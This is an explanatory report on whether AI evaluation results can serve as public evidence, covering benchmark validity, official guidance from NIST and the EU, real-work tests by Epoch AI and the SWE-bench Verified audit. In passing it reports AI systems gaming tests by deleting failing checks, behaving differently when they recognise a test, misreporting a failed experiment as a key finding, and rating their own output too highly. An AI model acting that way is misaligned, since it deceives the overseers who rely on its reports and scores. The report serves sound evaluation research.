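# Validity, transparency and reproducibility as criteria for treating AI evaluation results as public evidence

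## Evaluation results and public evidence

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, and an evaluation result is the score or finding from running a specified system on specified tasks under specified conditions. Many results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, designed to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they announce a new model, and other organisations collect them on leaderboards. Regulators, buyers, journalists and researchers then use the scores, though most of them had no part in the testing.

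Three criteria help to decide whether a result can serve as public evidence. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. Transparency means disclosing what the test covered, how it worked, who ran it and what they left out, so that a reader can assess the result. Reproducibility means that other people can obtain a consistent result from the same materials and conditions. A result can meet one criterion and fail another. A well-documented test that anyone can download and repeat exactly may still teach them little if it measures something other than its name suggests. If a developer runs an excellent test in private and publishes only the score, outsiders cannot know how good the test was.

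Suppose a published table gives one score for each model on each benchmark. On a coding benchmark of 400 tasks, Model A scores 68% and Model B scores 64%, and a reader concludes that A is the better programmer. If each model attempted each task once, A solved 272 tasks and B solved 256, so the conclusion rests on a difference of 16 tasks. It also depends on choices the tester made, none of which appear in the table.

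### The parts of a score

The name "Model A" may refer to several different systems. A developer can release more than one version under the same name, and the same version can run with or without safeguards, or on the computers of different companies. In July 2026, government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a guide, *Best Practice*, which warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One provider might limit how much text the model can take in, or store the model's numbers at lower precision.

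A benchmark score also depends on the items. A coding benchmark might consist of short puzzles that need a single function, or of repairs to large existing programs, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. If 300 of the 400 tasks are in Python, the score mostly measures how well the model codes in Python.

The prompt is the text the tester puts around each item, including the instructions, the required answer format and perhaps a worked example. A model that writes correct code in the wrong format may get no credit. The International Network advises testers to score every model's answers the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. If the tester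 spent a month on elicitation for model A and ran model B with a default prompt, some of the four-point gap between them is due to the difference in elicitation.

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model the test items, collects its outputs and scores them. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this software, argues that the harness now determines what a benchmark score means. For example, a harness that stops every attempt after ten minutes fails a model that would have succeeded with more time. Many coding tests also put the model in an agent scaffold, software that lets it use tools over many steps to open files, run its own code and correct its mistakes. Such tests measure the model and scaffold together, so a score of 68% with a good scaffold is weak evidence of how the model would perform without one.

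The same language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because it draws each fragment of text from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely fragment, but some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. Testers can usually also set the reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises both the score and the cost.

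A grader then has to decide whether each answer is correct. For code, the grader is often a program that runs the answer against a set of checks. Where no program can judge the answer, testers may use a second language model with a marking guide, and they need to compare its marks with human marks on a sample. Graders are sometimes wrong. Faulty code can pass weak checks, and a model that deletes a failing check may get credit for a success.

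Finally, the rule for turning many marks into one percentage can reverse a ranking. Suppose the tester in the invented case gave each model five attempts at each task. Model A solves 272 tasks every time and never solves the other 128. Model B solves 200 tasks every time and 140 on exactly two of the five attempts, and it never solves the other 60.

| How the tester counts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
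| Average over all attempts | 68% | 64% |
| Task counts if at least one attempt succeeds | 68% | 85% |
| Task counts if at least three attempts succeed | 68% | 50% |

All three rows are correct, and each suits a different purpose. Someone who can check every answer and discard the bad ones may care most about the second row, where B is well ahead. The third row is more useful to someone who wants the model to work unsupervised.

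The score covers only these tasks. To conclude from 68% that "A is the better programmer", the reader has to assume that A would come out ahead again if the tester repeated the test, and that it would also do so on other tasks of the same kind. The reader also has to assume that the tasks measure programming skill and not, say, familiarity with well-known exercises, and that this skill carries over to the work they have in mind. Evaluators call the ability or tendency that a test aims to measure, here coding skill, the construct. The International Network tells them to define it precisely before they run anything, partly because the definition limits the claims that anyone can draw from the result. A modest claim, such as "this version of A, with this scaffold, solved more of these 400 tasks than B did", needs few of these assumptions but is less useful to someone choosing a model.

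### What makes evidence public

Public evidence is a result that people outside the organisation that produced it can assess and rely on in a decision or an argument. Inside the organisation, a score of "68%" with no further detail may be enough, because an engineer who sees it can ask a colleague about the scaffold, open the logs, or repeat the run with another prompt. Outside readers were not present at the test and usually cannot question the tester, so any detail the publication omits is lost to them.

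Readers' interests may also conflict with the tester's. First-party results come from the model's own developer, who has models to sell. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that without well-designed evaluations governments risk relying on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information. A developer can report selectively without saying anything false, for example by running ten benchmarks and publishing only the six best scores. Third-party results, which someone other than the developer reports, remove one conflict of interest but may bring others, since an outside tester can depend on the developer for money or for access to the model. For this reason *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A public result should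 be able to persuade a reader who does not assume the tester's good faith, even though a conflict of interest does not make a tester dishonest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly says that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs wholly on "institutional faith".

Evaluation results have the most direct consequences in regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) write that a result could lead the EU's AI Office to request more information or new safety measures, to have the model withdrawn from the market or, in extreme cases, to impose a fine.

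A benchmark score can also reduce a developer's obligations. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer of general-purpose AI (GPAI) skip independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. Such a rule reverses the usual incentive to score high. A developer advertising Model A's coding skill would prefer a score of 68% to 64%, but if the benchmark measured skill at breaking into computers and Model B were the reference model, the same developer would have reason to prefer 64%.

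Buyers also use evaluation results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has reported an agreement between its AI testing centre and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation during procurement. Buyers tend to have narrow questions. For example, a tax office with thirty-year-old software wants to know which model can maintain that software, and a general coding score is only indirect evidence of that.

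Researchers use evaluation results to compare methods and trace trends, but a difference in harness or prompt between two studies can look like progress. They can also miss trends if they rely on a single published score for each model. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, reports tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, measured here as a combination of consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure, improved only marginally. The researchers found this by running tasks repeatedly and varying the conditions. One accuracy score per model, collected from announcements, would have shown only the rise in accuracy.

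Public debate is often where scores are cited with the least information about test conditions. A newspaper may report that A beats B, an investor may cite the newspaper, and a campaigner for or against a new law may cite the investor. By then the 400 tasks are usually no longer mentioned, and a reader who wants to check the claim has to find the original publication, which may not include the details.

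### The criteria in official texts

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of 30 January 2026, says that consistent practices to support "validity, transparency, and reproducibility" have only begun to emerge. It invited comments until 31 March on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The voluntary guide covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs and scores the test. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, but NIST also sought the views of people who use evaluation reports, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists.

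The announcement does not define validity, transparency or reproducibility. The draft is organised by stage of work rather than by criterion, and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, then analysing and reporting the results. The last part involves all three criteria. According to Princeton University's researchers, Practice 3.2 deals with sharing evaluation details and data, including transcripts of what the model did, and Practice 3.3 with reporting qualified claims. The researchers approved of the structure but thought that the draft relied too heavily on accuracy. They pointed out that an ordinary accuracy score cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Models A and B differ in this way when each has five attempts. Only the consistent kind of failure allows targeted precautions, so the researchers wanted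 repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. NIST's news listing in early December 2026 includes neither a final version nor a new number for it, though the listing is not exhaustive. NIST has meanwhile adopted new names and document numbers. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), an announcement of 24 November, presents a draft numbered SP 2400-801, and a NIST (2026) bulletin of 9 November presents a draft on attacks against AI systems, numbered SP 2400-102. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A final AI 800-2 could therefore appear under a different number and centre name.

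The EU's criteria are slightly different. Its Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

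According to the glossary, internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. A developer may show this by, for example, using large enough samples or keeping test data out of training. External validity means that testers have calibrated an evaluation well enough for its results to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment", which a developer might show by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent model evaluation results" from the same data, techniques, code and conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate or improve on the results.

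In the invented case, if a fault in the grader had wrongly failed twenty of B's answers, internal validity would suffer, because B would actually have solved 276 tasks, four more than A. If the grader worked perfectly but every task was a short puzzle, the score would be accurate for short puzzles, but its external validity would be weak for a reader who needed help with large programs.

Paskov and colleagues had proposed the same three criteria the year before, together with a fourth, portability. Their paper was meant partly for the people drafting the Code, and its definition of reproducibility is almost word for word the one in the Code. The drafters may have taken it from the paper, or both may have drawn on an older source. An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run and assess it on their own equipment without much engineering work. Paskov and colleagues included this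 criterion because, under the AI Act, the developer, the AI Office and independent experts acting for the Office may each need to run evaluations. A result can be reproducible in principle even if the evaluation is not portable, for instance because the harness works only on the developer's own machines. The Code does not list portability, but it allows the use of public tools and technical standards as evidence of reproducibility.

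NIST uses the single term "validity" for what the EU divides into two concepts. These texts also differ on construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures what its name implies. Paskov and colleagues include it in external validity, the International Network treats construct and external validity as related but separate, and the Code's glossary does not define it. Yet anyone who takes coding tasks as a measure of programming skill is relying on construct validity.

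The larger difference is transparency, which is missing from the EU's list of requirements for rigour and from that of Paskov and colleagues, although they say their four criteria foster it. The Code of Practice covers publication in a separate measure on public transparency. It also lets a developer show reproducibility by releasing data, code and documentation securely to the AI Office. A result could therefore satisfy Appendix 3 while the public saw very little of it. That is reasonable in a text written for a regulator, which has legal powers to demand information that journalists and ordinary buyers lack. NIST's list suits those readers better because they cannot judge the other two criteria without disclosure.

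The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. Its July 2026 guide builds on AI 800-2, notes the requirements of Appendix 3, and is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guide covers setting an objective, choosing a benchmark, designing the procedure, eliciting performance, writing code, running the test and finding faults. Its instructions include keeping full logs alongside summary statistics and tuning prompts on different items from those used for the final score.

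The guide leaves out several kinds of test, such as studies of how much AI helps people with a task, and refers readers elsewhere for detail on agents. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats this exclusion, although it says the recommended practices can make results easier to interpret. The guide has sections that correspond to the first two parts of NIST's draft but none for the third, on analysis and reporting, apart from scattered advice such as to state the uncertainty of a score. An evaluator could follow the whole guide, report 68% and 64%, and still have no guidance on whether "A is the better programmer" is a fair conclusion. ISED's post, part of a series by the network's members, partly fills this gap by advising evaluators to explain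 where their results may not generalise. But it is also written for evaluators, and it helps readers only when evaluators have followed it.

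## Validity: whether a score supports the claim

Examiners and psychologists faced the reader's problem with Models A and B long before anyone tested an AI system. An examiner who sees a pupil answer forty questions has to infer the pupil's mathematical ability, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that intelligence tests have existed for over a century, and psychologists are still trying to make them more valid. Most specialists in testing now hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test. On this view, nobody can say whether a coding benchmark is valid without specifying what they want to conclude from it.

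### From tests to interpretations

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, about how to validate tests of qualities for which no better measure exists. An employer can compare a typing test with how fast people type at work, but nobody has a direct measure of anxiety to compare with a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating the inference from a score by testing a set of related predictions. A theory of anxiety might imply that scores should rise before an examination and that some groups of people should score higher than others. Each prediction that holds gives some support to interpreting the score as a measure of anxiety, and each one that fails counts against either the questionnaire or the theory.

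Samuel Messick, writing mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, extended validity from what a score means to what people do with it. A reading test might be good evidence that a child reads below the average for their age but poor evidence that the child should repeat a year. Messick also described two ways a test can mismeasure its construct. It can leave out part of the construct, as a driving test without a motorway does. Its scores can also depend on something outside the construct, as when difficult English in a mathematics paper lowers the marks of pupils still learning the language. The American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing have adopted this broad view in their joint standards.

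In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued instead that validity is a property of the test itself. They held that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. An AI evaluator who took this view would still have to show that coding skill, rather than familiarity with the exercises, caused the scores.

The interpretive view is useful because it lets a reader keep the conclusions that an imperfect test does support. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, since human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. A reader who dismissed the test because it fails to measure reasoning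 would also lose the conclusion about linear algebra.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, who developed this approach from the early 1990s, asks test users to write out their reasoning from what happened in the test to the decision they want to make, and then to check each step. The reasoning usually has four steps.

| Inference | Models A and B | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| From observed performance to score | A's 400 programs yield 272 passes | Faulty checks, or a time limit that hurts one model more |
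| From score to expected score on similar tasks | A would solve about 68% of all tasks of this kind | Too few tasks, or an unrepresentative selection |
| From expected score to construct | A has more programming skill than B | Tasks that omit much of programming or reward something else |
| From construct to decision | The company should buy A | Price, speed, or the cost of A's mistakes |

Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one does not support another. An engineer who rereads all 800 programs and confirms every mark has established the first step but has not supported the third. Adding more tasks of the same kind strengthens only the second. The last step also depends on values and circumstances outside the test. Suppose A is the better programmer but costs five times as much as B. A firm whose staff check all code anyway could accept that A is more skilled and still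 buy B.

Doubts about the steps in the chain also add up. A reader who is 90% sure of each of the four steps, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies a similar idea to tests of AI agents, where several automated stages stand between the model's behaviour and the published number. It treats validity failures as compounding across three layers of this pipeline and offers a way to calculate this compounding, which evaluators have usually discussed only in words.

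Comparisons are in one respect easier to defend than single scores, because a fault changes the gap between two models only when it affects them differently. If faulty checks wrongly fail 20 correct programs from each model, both percentages are 5 points too low, but the gap between them is right. A ten-minute limit affects the models differently if A is fast and B is slow.

In Kane's approach, more ambitious interpretations need more evidence. The claim that A would probably solve more tasks of this kind than B needs only the first two steps.

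### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence differently, into five kinds of validity from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the method to three questions for policymakers to ask: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the evidence from the test support the claim?

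Part of the first question is whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something that testers can measure directly, such as the share of a company's repair requests that a model completes. A construct, such as programming skill or intelligence, has to be inferred. A claim about a criterion close to the test needs much less support than a claim about a construct. "A is the better programmer" is a claim about a construct, and all five kinds of validity bear on it.

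A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases. Programmers read other people's code, find faults, choose designs and work out what a vague request means, and a benchmark of short exercises omits most of this. The mix of tasks also matters. Suppose the 400 tasks each require a single function, 300 in Python and 100 in Java. A solves 216 in Python and 56 in Java, while B solves 192 and 64.

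| | Python (300 tasks) | Java (100 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 56% | 68% |
| Model B | 64% | 64% | 64% |

A leads only because the benchmark has three times as many Python tasks. At the same success rates, both models would score 64% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. The results can still plausibly be read as showing that A is better at short Python functions, but not at short functions in general.

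Criterion validity is the extent to which a score agrees with a standard that people already have reason to trust. A software firm could give several models the same fifty repairs from its backlog, have experienced programmers judge the results without knowing which model wrote them, and see whether models with higher benchmark scores did better. If the firm does this at about the same time as the benchmark run, psychologists call the evidence concurrent. If it uses January's scores to forecast which model's changes its staff will accept by June, the evidence is predictive. Two models are too few for either check, since their order would match the benchmark's half the time by chance. The standard must also be a good one, and a second benchmark of short Python functions would add little.

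Construct validity is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that the test measures programming skill and nothing else. Patterns in the scores provide part of the evidence. There is convergent evidence if models that do well on this test also do well on other programming tests. If the scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a general knowledge quiz, the test lacks discriminant evidence and may be measuring something broader than programming. Structural evidence comes from comparing parts of the test. If writing new code and finding faults are separate skills, scores on the two kinds of task should not simply rise and fall together.

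None of these checks is possible until someone has defined programming skill. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels that evaluators tend to conflate. The background concept is the loose everyday idea, here "being good at programming". The systematised concept is an explicit definition, perhaps "the ability to change an existing program as a written request asks without breaking its other functions". The measurement instrument is the benchmark with its scoring rule, and the measurements are the individual scores. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers usually go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two people can then argue about whether a benchmark is good when they actually disagree about what programming is.

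External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. If the tester used tidy tasks with clear instructions, the result may not hold for a company with its own tools and twenty years of undocumented code. The company can try both models on its own work to get an answer that applies to it.

The remaining kind, consequential validity, concerns the effects of interpreting and using the score. If government buyers choose models by this benchmark, developers have a reason to train for short Python functions, and offices that depend on Java may end up with worse tools. Salaudeen and colleagues see a particular risk where results systematically disadvantage certain groups. Some testing specialists, including James Popham in 1997, have objected that these effects matter but are not part of validity, because a score can be accurate however people use it. The objection is more convincing for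 a claim such as "A solved more tasks" than for "offices should choose models by this score", because the second claim recommends a use and the effects of that use bear on whether the recommendation is justified.

| Claim | Do A's and B's results support it? |
|---|---|
| This version of A, with this scaffold, solved more of these 400 tasks than B did | Yes, if the grader was right |
| A is better at short Python functions | Probably, though new tasks and repeated runs would make it firmer |
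| A is better at short functions in any language | No, since B led in Java |
| A will do more of our company's programming | Unknown until someone tries both models there |
| A is the better programmer | No |

Salaudeen and colleagues make the same kind of assessment of a real benchmark, GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of them correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this type in these three sciences. It isn't enough to show that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised fields, because the benchmark leaves out subjects such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. They find the claim that the model has general reasoning ability largely unsupported. They describe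 their scoring as subjective, and another panel might score the claims differently, but their reasons are specific enough to dispute.

They also want regulators to require developers to state, before deploying an AI system in a critical area such as healthcare, which claims its evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for them. This would make the developer, which knows most about the test, responsible for justifying the claims.

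### What benchmark designers report

Benchmark designers often leave that argument out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how papers that introduce benchmarks for large language models deal with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189 articles, and a relevance screen by the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these against the full criteria and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

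Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Benchmark developers often chose items for convenience. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% took some, about 39% altogether. (Their recommendations mention only the 27.0%.) They illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's success on AIME questions therefore does not predict how well it will handle large numbers. In Kane's terms, the inference from the score to performance on similar tasks holds only if those tasks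 also have easy arithmetic.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, state what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for instance by checking whether a strict answer format lowers scores.
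3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused dataset and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability in question or for some other reason.
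8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity, from the definition through to the final claim.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. Its designers said it was useful for probing "informal reasoning ability" and attributed its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on primary-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning. They would have liked the designers to assess how much each problem depends on reading and how much on reasoning. The designers also didn't analyse errors, though other researchers later did.

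The review has weaknesses. Most articles had a single main reviewer, and when two people independently reviewed a sample of 46, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, though developers may cite those in announcements. And it records what designers reported, so a benchmark without a definition might still predict performance at work very well, although readers couldn't tell that from its paper.

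### A test against real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has made an unusually direct check of external validity by giving models its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help.

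In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the points on which graders would judge an Epoch employee. The paper stresses that this is still a failed task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The points a model meets may also be the easy ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

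The two newer models compared in the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in the round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. People graded the work by hand. Models would have been doubtful substitutes because they ranked their own output above better human work.

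A buyer who read the index as a measure of usefulness at this kind of work would have expected little difference between the two models. The result is good evidence against that reading, but it comes from a small test at one organisation. With 11 tasks, as in October, full marks on two tasks where the other model got none would be enough to create an 18-point gap in the average. Chance also affects the scores when there is only one attempt per task. Epoch set the tasks and judged the results by its own taste, which other employers may not share. For example, its designer preferred a simple chart to Fable 5.1's cluttered one.

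The average is also a poor guide to how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Tasks leave the test once models master them, so the average covers only work that is still difficult for models.

Other tests give a different order. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, built the GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. It chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to matter most, and deliberately left out others such as government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. This result and Epoch's can both be right, because "real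 work" means something different in each.

### The argument against general benchmarks

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd assortments of objects, and the last door, marked "everything else", leads outside. The paper compares benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability to this museum. Its main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks.

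Raji and colleagues question the inference from performance on a set of tasks to a general ability. To sample a general ability fairly, a designer would need an account of what it consists of, in order to decide which tasks belong and in what proportions. The designers of these benchmarks had no such account, and their choices reflected what data and tasks were available. A high score therefore shows success on a particular collection of tasks, which somebody assembled at a particular time for particular purposes. Adding more tasks does not supply the missing account. Calling a benchmark "general" obscures the designers' choices and encourages a whole field to work towards them. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, and recommend using other methods alongside them, such as audits and error analysis.

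One reply is that a measure of general ability can be useful without a complete theory. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and psychologists have long used what the scores have in common as a summary. Bean and colleagues note that researchers are trying similar techniques on benchmark scores. Such an index can be informative without covering everything. In November, for instance, the two models at the top of Epoch's index were at least serious candidates for Epoch's work.

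An index can summarise only the tests that go into it, and its total can conceal differences that matter to a user. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering, however, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A reader who assumed that the model ranked first overall was also the better programmer would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

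### Scores and rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt shares much of this criticism but is more hopeful. According to Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but repairable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied both where they went wrong and why they still drove progress. In his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he explains much of this by the difference between scores and rankings. A model's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another, but the order of the models often stays the same.

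The best evidence comes from ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Salaudeen and Hardt later built a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet and trained a series of well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs again ranked in much the same order. ImageNet scores were therefore usually reliable for choosing between designs, but not for predicting a model's accuracy on other datasets.

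This is harder with language models because their developers choose their own training data, whereas every model in the ImageNet studies learned from the same data. Some language models have been trained much more than others on the kinds of task in a benchmark, even if they have never seen its items. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt gave older and newer models the same additional training on such tasks. On the two benchmarks they studied, the newer models' advantage over older ones built with similar computing power largely disappeared. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task training before ranking them.

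This repair also changes the meaning of the ranking, which now compares how good the models can become at a task after equal preparation. That comparison is useful to a researcher or a company that plans to train a model further. A buyer who will use the model as sold gets the developer's preparation with it, and may care little about where the skill came from. To apply the repair, outsiders also need permission and technical means to train the model, which many developers do not give them.

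A ranking can support a choice between the models in it if there is evidence that their order carries over to the intended use. A company that has already decided to buy either A or B needs only to know which will do better on its work. The order is more likely to hold for models that are far apart in the ranking than for close neighbours, which can swap places after a small change in the tasks, as A and B do between Python and Java.

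A ranking cannot show whether the best model is good enough. In Epoch's November round, Fable 5.2 was well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra but still failed every task by the employee standard, so a manager deciding whether to hand over the work had to look at the absolute result. A regulator asking whether a model could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack also needs an absolute result, because even the weakest model on a list may be capable enough to do harm. The EU's rule for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model uses a comparison, but it works only if someone has already established from other evidence that the reference model is acceptably safe.

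## How scores lose validity

Problems in how a test is designed or run can make both scores and rankings misleading. Published audits describe four common causes. A model may already have the answers, the grader may mark work wrongly, the tester may bring out too little or too much of what the model can do, or the model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Some of these raise scores and others lower them, so a reader cannot correct for them by subtracting the same amount from every result. A publisher can check for each of them and report what it found.

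### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Contamination occurs when a model has seen test answers in its training data or can access them during the test, and it generally raises the score. Suppose Model A saw the answers to 40 of the 400 coding tasks during training and solved all 40, but would otherwise have solved only 20 of them. Without contamination, it would have passed 252 tasks instead of 272, four fewer than Model B.

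The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023. Each task is based on a reported problem that a contributor fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. It does not see the tests, which check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

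Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because some tests rejected correct fixes and some descriptions left out things the tests required. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500, which it released on 13 August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems. Developers across the industry began to report scores on it when they announced new models.

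Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. The audit covered 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

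OpenAI audited the tasks that were most likely to have faults, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because 362 tasks were not audited. Even so, it is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated, partly on the grounds that three people had vetted every task.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

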